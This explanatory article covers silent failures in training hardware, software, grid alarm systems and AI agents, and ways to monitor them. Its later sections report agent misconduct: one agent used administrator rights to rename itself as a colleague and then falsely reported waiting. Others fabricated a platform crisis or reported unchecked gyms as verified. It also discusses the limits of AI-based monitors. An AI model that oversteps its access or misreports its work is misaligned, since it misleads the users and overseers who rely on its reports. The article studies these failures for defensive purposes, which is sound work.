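Training a language model takes many steps, each building on the last. At each step, the software calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers mostly watch the loss, a measure of the model's error on its training text.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they silently corrupted data. They trained identical models on each one and on a healthy server, using software that made healthy servers agree exactly, so any difference had to come from corruption. On the worst server, the gradient error reached 5.1% of the gradient's size. When they trained models from scratch, the loss on the faulty servers stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's. One server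 showed no difference until step 450.

The drift often did little harm. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's model. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero on a test where the healthy server's model scored 91%. The same server gave normal results on other tasks.

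These experiments can't show how often a large training run suffers such damage. Each used a single server, and all the faulty servers had already failed a test, so subtler defects are missing from the sample. Measuring also changed the result, because when the researchers compared intermediate values more often, the processors worked less hard and one server made far fewer errors. For larger runs, Ma and colleagues cite reports from 2024, in which Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption and Google estimated one event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

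### TrainCheck

Most of the silent training errors that developers report come from software. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 such errors, mostly from public bug reports and forums. Users' code caused 32%, training frameworks another 32%, and hardware 12%. People who post on forums rarely run thousands of processors, so hardware's share may be higher in the largest runs.

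One of the errors affected BLOOM-176B, a language model trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. The software split most of the model among several GPUs but kept a full copy of certain small layers on each one. Because of a bug, the software limited the size of updates to these layers on only the first GPU, so the copies, which should have been identical, slowly diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers did not notice the inconsistency for 10 days.

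Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to discover rules like this automatically. It first records a run of a correct training program, usually an official example, including which functions the program calls and how the model changes. It then generates possible rules from templates such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always comes before that one", and tests each rule against the recording. Many rules hold only in some situations, so TrainCheck looks for a precondition that is true in every case where the rule held and false in every case where it failed. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

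For BLOOM, the rule is that two copies of a weight must match, provided the software has not split the weight among GPUs. Without that precondition, the rule failed 38 times in the recording for every time it held, because most weights are split. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it.

TrainCheck then checks its rules during new training runs. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors based on loss, accuracy and similar measures found two. TrainCheck's report identified the exact cause of 10 of the 18 errors and something close to the cause of the other eight. It found the BLOOM bug with rules learned from a run on just two GPUs. It also helped diagnose six open bugs with unknown causes.

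After TrainCheck learned rules from five or six examples, fewer than 2% of the rules raised false alarms on programs without known bugs. A real error can still produce a confusing report. In one case, TrainCheck listed 100 broken rules, of which 52 pointed to the bug. Many of the others were easy to dismiss, such as a rule requiring a call to a function that the program's model doesn't use. Checking 100 rules typically slowed realistic training by less than 2%.

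TrainCheck missed two errors. In one, the program miscalculated how many steps it should take and stopped too early, although each step was correct. To catch this, TrainCheck would have had to compare the calculated number with the number the user intended, but it does not track ordinary numerical variables because that would slow training too much. In the other, the program trained the model correctly but saved a corrupted copy, and TrainCheck did not examine the variables inside the saving routine.

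TrainCheck's detection rate also depends on the programs it learns from. It detected an average of 82% of the 18 errors after learning from two similar programs, and 76% after learning from five random tutorials. One error involved a feature that only 1 of the 15 available tutorials used. Few teams have adopted checks this thorough, and Jiang and Huang (2026) note in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* that practitioners still rely on coarse, noisy signals. *torchtest2* (2026) runs simpler checks before training starts, so it cannot detect a processor that fails in the third week.

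### What each remedy can detect

| Remedy | What it compares | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer test | A test calculation with its known result | Defective processors | Defects the test does not trigger; bugs in other programs |
| End-to-end check | A final result with a property recorded at the start | Corruption anywhere in between | Errors present from the start |
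| Duplicate computation | Two results of the same calculation | Errors in only one of them | Bugs and bad inputs that both share |
| Reconciliation | The recorded or intended state with a measurement | Records that no longer match reality | A mistaken intention |

Operators can use known-answer tests without knowing anything about the programs that a server normally runs. Meta (2022) recommends running the tests both during maintenance and alongside ordinary work. Tests during maintenance have to fit into limited downtime, and tests alongside ordinary work can slow down other programs.

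Such tests miss many faults that other methods catch. For one common type of server, Mitra and colleagues report that a few days of testing before use caught 12% of the machines with defective chips. Later tests caught 29%, the investigation of crashes and other suspicious events caught 49%, and checks built into important services caught the remaining 10%. The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because each method examined only the machines that earlier ones had missed, but they suggest that a fleet needs all four.

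End-to-end checks can protect a long chain of operations without examining each link. For example, if a program counts a table's rows before compressing it and again after decompressing it, the two counts would expose missing rows like those at Meta. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work of training, has a similar check. For matrices *A* and *B*,

(column sums of *A*) × *B* = column sums of (*A* × *B*).

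According to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), such checksums can detect and correct errors with much less overhead than protection in hardware alone. But they did not detect corruption reliably when Ma and colleagues tried them on their faulty servers. Rounding may be part of the reason, since it makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy processor.

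Ma and colleagues therefore favour duplicate computation. In large training runs, many groups of processors usually hold copies of the same model. Each group calculates a gradient from its own share of the data, and all of them apply the average. TrainCheck's rule about matching copies can't catch a wrong gradient, because the average changes every copy equally. Ma and colleagues propose an extra group that repeats one other group's calculation at each step and compares the gradients. With 64 groups, this adds about 1.6% to the computation. It would have only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a single wrong gradient, but it would soon catch a group that erred at every step. A mismatch doesn't show which of the two groups is wrong, so a third calculation is needed to find out.

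Others repeat a calculation only where an error would matter most. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for suspicious weight updates and then repeat the latest training step. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that faults did lasting damage in the calculations that determine how strongly each word attends to the others. Their method repeats those calculations and adds two safeguards that need less computation. It made training 1.65% to 6.76% slower. Both teams injected artificial faults into models with about 1.3 billion parameters or fewer, so neither result shows how well the methods would work on real defects in a much larger run.

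Reconciliation would have helped in Azure, where the storage manager's record of a server's capacity was wrong. A program that regularly measured the capacity could have found the mismatch before the first crash, as long as it didn't get its measurements through the same faulty reporting code. Reconciliation would also have caught the training run that stopped too early by comparing the number of steps completed with the number the user had requested.

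### Rules that nobody has written

The software raises no alarm when a wrong state agrees with every available comparison and breaks no stated rule. Similarly, an error shared by all the sensors leaves no residual. Suppose someone enters 3 metres instead of 2 as the tank's target level. The controller fills the tank to 3 metres, the mass balance holds and the measured level matches the target. An AI agent can also carry out the wrong task without raising an alarm.

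A complete specification would close this gap, but one is rarely available. Lou and colleagues say that the 15 silent failures in their study would be hard to detect without detailed specifications, and that OmegaGen's watchdogs are generally ineffective against such failures. Developers can add their own assertions to OmegaGen, but they have to anticipate the error first. TrainCheck reduces that work by learning rules from sound programs, but if all the examples contain the same bug, it may learn the bug as correct behaviour.

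No one can state a language model's correct weights in advance. Most of the models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on faulty servers were as accurate as the one fine-tuned on a healthy server, so testing the finished models would not have identified the corrupted ones. The researchers could identify them only because the healthy server had done the same work.

Users can judge a system's results by what they needed, even where no rule exists. Customers, for example, were the first to report Azure's disconnected machines. A supervisor who can't count on complaints can check a random sample of results by hand. If 300 out of 300 are correct, the error rate is probably below 1%. A sample of that size could reveal a web server that often returns the wrong kind of file, but it would almost certainly miss a processor that makes one mistake in seven weeks.

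## When the monitor itself fails

Monitors are programs too, so they can fail silently like the systems they check. A supervisor who gets no alerts may assume that nothing is wrong. This happened in an Ohio control room on 14 August 2003, in the two hours before a blackout cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how monitoring software failed that afternoon at both FirstEnergy, the utility in whose area the blackout began, and the Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated reliability across the region.

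### The blackout of 14 August 2003

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops producing usable results |
| 13:07 | An analyst gets correct results by hand but leaves the automatic runs switched off |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines touches a tree and trips |
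| 15:08 | Staff restart the main server, but the alarms still don't work |
| 15:32 | The second line trips |
| 15:41 | The third line trips |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:04 | MISO's software is fully back in automatic operation |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line trips, and the blackout begins to spread |

MISO used its state estimator's results to check whether the loss of one more line or generator would cause an overload. At 12:15 those results disagreed too much with the meter readings, because the estimator's model of the grid still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the line's status, but while investigating he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

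MISO discovered this at about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because another line had tripped and its status didn't reach the software automatically. A MISO operator mistakenly said that this line was in service, so an engineer spent about 20 minutes looking for a solution on that assumption. Both times, the estimator correctly exposed a contradiction between the model and the readings. MISO lost its warnings because its staff took too long to find the false entry and a repair left the monitor switched off.

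FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control software continued to collect correct readings and send them to neighbouring organisations. When the main server failed, the backup took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm program. The backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds could take 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid readings, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed.

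The server failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server and saw that all the expected processes were running. The staff did not tell the operators about the failure or check with them that the alarms worked.

The operators also received warnings by telephone. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility that owned part of one of the lines, called to say that the line had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. When AEP called again at 15:19, the operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. AEP then dismissed its own equipment's record as a "fluke", although a technician at the substation had confirmed the trip. Later calls came from power plants and from MISO. The operators discounted the calls because they had seen no alarms, although the calls were evidence that the alarms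 had failed.

### The other causes

The alarm failure did not bring down any lines. The first three major lines tripped at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. The Task Force groups the causes under four headings:

- FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, especially the risk of unstable voltage around Cleveland and Akron.
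- Its staff did not recognise that the system was deteriorating. This group includes the failed alarms, the lack of backup tools and poor communication.
- It did not control the trees.
- The regional reliability organisations did not provide effective support.

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that set the grid's reliability standards, largely agreed. However, NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* concludes that the voltage problem was a separate deficiency that did not start the blackout. NERC also refused to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, because it attributed the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, including the decision to run the alarm program without anything to detect its failure. FirstEnergy's staff told the Task Force that the program had failed before, though in other ways.

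With working alarms, the operators would have had about an hour to act between the loss of the first line and the loss of the fourth. The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in that time, more than a fifth of the area's load, could have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators had never trained for emergencies on a simulator, so it is uncertain whether they would have acted in time.

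A team at GE Energy, which made the software, took about eight weeks to find the bug, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*. Two processes could write to the same data at the same moment, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only during a window of milliseconds, and GE said the software had run for more than three million hours without the bug appearing.

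Even after three million hours without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one per million hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. More than 100 utilities used the software. If each ran it continuously, that rate would mean nearly one failure a year somewhere. Better testing might not have found this bug, but a simple check could have revealed that the alarms had stopped.

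### Making silence raise the alarm

The absence of alarms at FirstEnergy was itself suspicious. NERC notes that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in the hour and a half before the operators suspected a fault. If 40 alarms usually arrive at random times over 90 minutes, the chance of none in a given 15 minutes is about 1 in 800. Real alarms come in clusters, so the true chance is higher, but an alert for unusually long gaps between alarms would probably still have gone off well before the first line tripped.

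A watchdog timer provides a faster check:

1. The timer counts down from a set value, such as 30 seconds.
2. The program resets the timer each time it finishes a round of work.
3. If the program stalls, the timer reaches zero and restarts the program, alerts someone, or both.

The timer usually has its own clock, so a stalled program can't stop it. But if a separate thread resets the timer, that thread may keep doing so while the alarm thread is stuck. And if the program gets stuck in a loop that includes the reset, the timer will never reach zero. The timer should alert someone as well as trigger a restart, because a restart alone may not be enough. FirstEnergy's alarms stayed frozen after the main server restarted.

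A monitoring program can send regular messages, called heartbeats, to another computer. That computer raises the alarm when the messages stop, so the failed program doesn't have to do anything. Suppose the program sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and the network loses one message in 1,000. An alarm after a single missing message would produce about nine false alarms a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would practically eliminate false alarms if the losses were independent, and would still detect a stopped program in about 30 seconds.

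A heartbeat can also carry a time stamp, which shows whether the program is working on current data:

```
alarm program, after each completed round of work:
    send the time of the newest reading it has processed

separate computer, every 10 seconds:
    if no message has arrived for 30 seconds:
        alert the supervisor: "alarm program has stopped"
    else if the newest reading is over 60 seconds old:
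        alert the supervisor: "alarm program is using old data"
```

Time stamps also help people at the screen. Every value should show when the sensor took the reading, because showing when the screen last refreshed makes old data look new. The display can turn a value grey once it is too old. FirstEnergy's flat-lined charts would then have looked different from charts of a steady grid. But time stamps are reliable only if the clocks are accurate. The Task Force found that many of the grid's recorders did not share a common time, which made it much harder to reconstruct the sequence of events. It recommended synchronising them by satellite.

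None of these checks proves that an alarm reaches a person. To test that, the system can create a harmless event every few minutes, such as opening an imaginary switch, and confirm that the alarm appears in the control room. This tests the whole path from the first reading to the screen. Such a test after the restart at 15:08 would have shown that the alarms were still not working.

The warning about a failed monitor also needs a path that does not depend on that monitor, ideally with its own computer, power supply and network connection. FirstEnergy's automatic pages still went out as its servers failed, but only to the computer staff, not to the operators who had to decide whether to trust the screens.

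NERC later required such warnings in two standards, *TOP-010-1(i)* for organisations that operate the grid and *IRO-018-1(i)* for regional coordinators such as MISO. Both call for a monitor that notifies the operators when the alarm program fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples. It advises that a stalled alarm program should not be able to disable its monitor, but it allows the monitor to be part of the same control system. In 2003, a monitor on the same servers as the alarm program might have survived the stall at 14:14 but would have stopped when the servers did.

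### How often to test a monitor

Some monitor failures stay hidden until someone runs a test. Suppose a monitor fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and people test it every *T* hours and repair it at once if it has failed. When λ*t* is small, the probability that it has failed by *t* hours after a test is about λ*t*. That probability rises steadily from zero to λ*T* by the next test, so its average is half the final value:

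average unavailability ≈ λ*T* / 2.

Unavailability is the share of time the monitor isn't working. The table uses a failure rate of 0.0001 per hour, or one failure about every 14 months of operation.

| Time between tests | λ*T* / 2 | Exact average | Time each year without a working monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44% | 33% | 122 days |
| 1,000 hours | 5% | 4.8% | 18 days |
| 1 day | 0.12% | 0.12% | 10.5 hours |
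| 1 minute | 0.00008% | 0.00008% | 26 seconds |

The approximation is poor for the yearly test because λ*T* is no longer small. The Task Force recommended independent testing of the grid's control software once a year. Yearly testing alone would leave this monitor out of action a third of the time, so it can only supplement more frequent tests.

Repair time also adds to the unavailability, by about 8λ, or 0.08%, if each repair takes 8 hours. This hardly matters when tests are 1,000 hours apart, but with daily tests it is two-thirds as large as the 0.12% from undetected failures.

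Most tests also miss some kinds of failure. Suppose a daily test detects nine failures in ten, and only a full test once a year detects the rest. The failures that the daily test can detect make the monitor unavailable about 0.1% of the time. The others occur at a tenth of the rate but can last for months, so they make it unavailable about 4.3% of the time. Making the daily test more thorough would therefore reduce the total much more than running it every minute, which would barely change it.

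### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection tests a monitor by deliberately causing a fault and recording whether the right alert reaches the right person in time. On the leaking tank, an engineer could disconnect the level gauge, freeze its reading, feed the controller a falling level while the valve reads closed, or suspend the alarm program. Each fault tests a different defence. For example, freezing the reading tests the time stamps, and suspending the alarm program tests the heartbeat.

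Engineers can start testing alerts before a system goes into service. *Validating Alerts in Cloud-Native Observability* (2025) presents OXN, a tool for online services made up of many small programs. Alerts in such services usually depend on simple rules and thresholds, which are easy to set up. OXN lets engineers experiment with these rules during development and routinely check whether the alerts fire.

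Some tests immediately show that a monitor is useless. For example, server heartbeats missed all 22 failures that Lou and colleagues reproduced. A good result is harder to interpret. If an alert fires in all of 30 tests, the monitor could still miss up to about 10% of faults. That estimate applies only to faults like the injected ones, and engineers tend to inject faults they have already thought of. Nobody had thought of FirstEnergy's bug, but a test didn't need to reproduce it to be useful. Suspending the alarm program would have had the same effect as the endless loop, and would have shown that nobody received a warning.

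Fault injection can also expose bugs that depend on timing. The Register reports that GE's team finally reproduced the failure by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms, which gave the two processes more chances to collide. In principle the same technique could have found the bug before 2003, but the search would have been harder without the team's rough idea of where to look in the alarm routine's million or so lines of code.

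Tests also carry risks. An engineer who silences an alarm for a test may forget to turn it back on, as MISO's analyst did with the estimator's trigger. The test software should therefore restore the alarm after a fixed time, unless someone extends the test, and then send a test event to confirm that the alarm works. If the equipment could cause harm, injecting false readings into a copy of the control software is safer than injecting them into the software that controls the valves.

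### Shared causes of failure

A second monitor greatly reduces the time without a working monitor if the two fail independently. If both have the failure rate in the table and staff test them at the same time each day, both will be out of action at once for about 2 millionths of the time. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as a bug in software they share, the figure rises to about 62 millionths, about 30 times as much. Removing the shared cause would then help far more than making each monitor more reliable.

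FirstEnergy's backup server did not protect against the stall because it took over the program in its stalled state. Similarly, both guidance units on Ariane 5 failed because they ran the same software on the same data. A backup that starts with no data from the failed program avoids inheriting a corrupted state, but it loses any waiting alarms and can still fail if the same conditions trigger the same bug.

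The monitor and the system it watches can also fail from the same cause. At FirstEnergy, an unusual combination of events and alarms on the grid triggered the bug. Emergencies produce many more alarms, so a monitor with a bug like this is most likely to fail during an emergency. The calculation of unavailability assumes that a monitor is equally likely to fail on a quiet day, so a monitor that works 99.9% of the time on average may be much less reliable in an emergency. Fault injection should therefore include floods of alarms.

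### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor that checks another monitor can also fail, so adding more monitors never guarantees that a failure will be detected. But each additional monitor can be much simpler than the one it checks. FirstEnergy's alarm routine had about a million lines of code, whereas a watchdog timer needs little more than a clock and a comparison. Two computers can also check each other by exchanging heartbeats, so a failure goes unnoticed only if both fail together.

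Eventually the chain reaches a person. If a test alarm sounds in the control room at eight every morning, the operator on duty knows when to expect it. People can overlook a missing alarm, as FirstEnergy's operators did, so the operator should have to record that it sounded, and another person should follow up if there is no record. After a few such layers, more monitoring adds little. Most of the remaining risk may come from failures that none of the layers can detect, as with the daily test that missed one failure in ten.

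This solution depends on each monitor being simpler than what it watches, or at least failing for different reasons. A monitor built from an AI agent may have neither advantage. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that such monitors inherit the limitations of the agents they watch, which creates "a potential regress". Monitors based on fixed rules can offer formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure. Rabanser and colleagues say that designing monitors that fail independently of the agents is an unsolved problem.

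Their experiments explain the concern. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and customer service tasks, and repeated each task five times. To measure consistency, they calculated

(2*p* − 1)²

for each task, where *p* is the proportion of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. Even the latest models achieved only modest consistency. Many also gave different results when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

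A monitor with the same weakness might catch an error in one run and miss it in the next. Suppose it misses an error by chance 10% of the time. Running it three times, and alerting the supervisor if any run finds a problem, would reduce the misses to 0.1% but could triple the false alarms. If the monitor instead misses the same 10% of errors every time, repetition won't help. Such a monitor would get a perfect consistency score, so consistency alone doesn't make a monitor trustworthy.

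These experiments measured how well agents carry out tasks, not how well they monitor each other, so the regress is plausible but was not measured. Checking an action can be easier than choosing it. For instance, a monitor may only need to compare a refund with the price on the receipt. But the researchers faced the same problem when they used a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules, and they acknowledge that this judge raises reliability concerns of its own.

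A team can test whether the monitor and the agent miss the same errors by planting known errors in the agent's trajectories and counting how many the monitor misses. It should keep a separate count for errors that the agent also fails to recognise when asked to check its work. If the monitor misses most of these, it adds little protection, however well it catches the rest. A fixed rule that catches only a few of them may then be more useful than a second agent.

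## AI agents that carry on after an error

When a step fails in an ordinary program, the program crashes or passes control to a handler. An AI agent usually does neither. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop:

```
until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches its step limit:
    send the task and the record so far to the model
    carry out the tool call that the model writes
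    add the result to the record
```

When a tool fails, the harness adds the error message to the record, and the model continues from it as it would from any other text. This often helps, since a model that reads "file not found" can look in another folder. But nothing in the loop requires the model to deal with the error. It may ignore the message or make up the result it needed, and the loop still ends with a final answer. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of running such systems, warns that a completed task is not necessarily a successful one. It also describes conventional log monitoring as inadequate for agent-specific failures such as hallucinated plans.

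*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching for Alex. It then sent a different colleague its question, addressed to Alex, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

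The agent never crashed, but its state contradicted the chat log from the moment it sent the message. It was waiting for Alex but had sent the question to someone else. A program that compared the agent's state with the log could have alerted a supervisor on the first turn of waiting.

### An invented platform crisis

In that run, an attentive reader could at least see that nothing was happening. An agent can also turn an error into output that looks like useful work. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, gives an example from a personal assistant that Wu built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner the results as messages. One nightly job uses a language model to extract points of interest from about 290 notes, and then uses it again to find themes that connect them. One night the job went wrong as follows:

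1. Some text copied from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which is invalid on its own.
2. The routine that packed the text into a request raised an exception partway through and left the request incomplete.
3. The program that passes requests to the language model rejected this one with an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging routine wrote the message to standard output, the channel on which the job also returned its results.
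5. The calling program stored everything from that channel as points of interest, so the store filled with error messages.
6. The language model looked for a theme in the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis did not exist.
7. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

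Ariane 5's main computer made a similar mistake when it treated a diagnostic pattern as flight data. The rocket swerved at once, but the assistant produced a fluent article on schedule. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and considers it worse than gray failure, because the person watching the system sees false evidence that it is healthy.

Wu made four kinds of changes to prevent a repeat, including removing invalid characters and warning the model about polluted input. The most important was adding a single redirection operator to send diagnostic messages to the separate error channel. With that in place, the language model would have had no error messages to interpret.

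The models in the assistant's jobs now also have instructions not to invent facts, and a list of phrases from past fabrications that they must not use. In one job, suspect kinds of wording, such as long causal chains and claims that something "therefore" had to happen, became 53% to 92% less common. Wu does not report how much less often the model writes something false, and treats such instructions as the last layer of defence.

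### Twenty-two silent incidents

The platform crisis is one of 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that Wu investigated in full. In each, the assistant was failing, or had failed, while every automated indicator showed it as healthy.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone omitted a step, or a diagnostic tool could not see the problem | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |
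| A program discarded the error or removed its cause | 5 | An alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", when the real cause was an exhausted quota |
| The design relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program expected three lines per item, but the model sometimes wrote two, so every later field shifted |
| The system turned bad input into a plausible falsehood | 4 | The platform crisis |
| The computer or an app behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A messaging app folded away long messages |

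Wu reports silences lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour silence began when the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the runtime reserved for its own use. Any text in that file triggered an instruction to the model to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention, and another program removed the code word from outgoing messages. The owner therefore saw no replies to their messages, although each component was working as designed.

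Backups to an external drive failed silently for 60 days because macOS denies scheduled jobs full access to the disk by default. The tools used to investigate ran under the same restriction and returned nothing, which the diagnosis recorded as a normal result. Wu rejected six explanations before finding the refusals in the operating system's log. The tools now distinguish "nothing there" from "access denied", just as the tank's controller should record that a level reading is missing instead of repeating the last one.

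In about 70% of cases, a person discovered the failure by reading the assistant's output and noticing, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, and reports that this still finds more failures than the automated checks do.

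Sixty-seven of those checks did nothing because their code was in a configuration file field with a different name from the one the program read. For months, the program ran an empty piece of code for each of these checks and recorded a pass. Wu discovered the mistake after deliberately breaking a new rule to test its check and seeing that the check did not react.

Wu also asked whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. None would have caught an incident outright, and two would have given partial warning. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought of checking what needed to be checked. Wu then added new checks that fully or partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring in the same form.

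The score of 0 out of 15 looks worse than it is, because the sample includes only silent incidents and so leaves out every problem that a check caught in advance. The 70% figure similarly excludes failures that tests caught before release, as well as failures that nobody has noticed yet. It may also reflect an unusually attentive owner.

The incidents come from one system on one computer. Wu and Claude, an AI model, ran the system and classified the incidents, and no independent person checked the classification. Claude also helped write the software, the incident reports and the paper. The frequencies may therefore not apply to other systems, but each incident has a published causal chain that others can examine.

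### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues studied many more systems than Wu did, but only finished runs of test tasks. They examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require tools such as a web browser. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the final failure and looked for anything in the run's record that contradicted the resulting error.

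| What happened before the failure | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The trajectory contained evidence against the error | 68 |
| An agent received the evidence and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on the evidence | 7 |
| An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged something wrong | 29 |
| Some response followed, such as a retry or a new plan | 34 |
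| A response removed the whole error | 0 |

Contrary evidence was present in 72% of the runs. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), an agent had the evidence and did nothing with it. In one run, an agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Faults in the Who&When runs usually occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through, which would be about step 9 of a 50-step run. The most common kind was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42% of the 95 runs), followed by fabrication (26%). Some agents gave a tool placeholder text, such as "your Google Maps API key", instead of a real value, and the tool reported success.

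Agents that did respond usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. One system's coordinating agent often noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but the loop then returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored, a weakness that rollback also has in ordinary programs.

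Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much correcting errors matters. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of acquiring one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 11% of runs survive 100 steps if agents never correct their errors, about 31% if they have a 5% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, and about 64% if that chance is 25%. The rates are illustrative, and the benefit depends on removing the error itself, which no response in the 95 runs did.

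The sample included only failed runs, so it left out any in which an agent used contrary evidence and went on to succeed. The 88% therefore does not measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general. Some agents in the sample did correct one mistake before a different one caused the run to fail.

A language model, Claude, also did all the annotation. It read each trajectory from beginning to end, so evidence that looked decisive in hindsight may not have stood out during the run. No human annotated the same runs with the same protocol. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues compared Claude's choice of step with the human labels in Who&When. They were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude's choice was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11.

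An ordinary text search, which did not rely on Claude, showed that the model provider's content filter ended 26 of the 58 longer Who&When runs by rejecting a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, and it would have looked like an ordinary answer to a user. Human labelers attributed 21 of these 25 failures to a different agent, so anyone who relied on their labels would have tried to repair the wrong part.

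### Finding the step that went wrong

A supervisor who knows that a run has failed still has to find the cause, and the record of a long run takes time to read. The annotators of *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run. Automated methods for finding the cause have the same task as the programs that diagnose circuits, except that nobody has a full description of how a language model should behave.

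Who&When is a collection of failed runs used to test such methods. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the step that would have avoided the failure if corrected. According to Wang and colleagues, the best of the original methods identified the agent in 53.5% of runs but the step in only 14.2%. The shorter runs in the collection have a median length of 10 steps. In a run of that length, a random guess at the step would be right 10% of the time.

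AgentRx tries to improve on this by giving a language model specific contradictions to consider. It works in five stages:

1. It converts the trajectory into a standard format.
2. It uses a language model to write constraints, which are rules the run should obey. Some come from the descriptions of the tools and from any written policy, such as a shop's rules on returns. Others come from the task and from what has happened so far.
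3. At each step, it determines which constraints apply and tests them. Ordinary code tests rules about exact values, and a language model tests rules about meaning.
4. It lists every violation with its step number and the evidence.
5. A second use of the language model, the judge, reads the task, the trajectory and the list. It chooses the first step that is sufficient to explain the failure, and it may disregard violations that seem irrelevant.

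In one example, a shop's agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx generates a constraint requiring that number to match the number of available options in the tool's result. The constraint applies only when the agent has said how many options are available. If the numbers differ, the supervisor gets both the agent's claim and the data that contradict it.

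Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs. People had marked the critical step in each run, defined as the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. The table gives the share of runs in which the method chose exactly that step. When the judge was tested alone, it was not given the violations.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
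| Customer service for a shop | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Incidents in a cloud service | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

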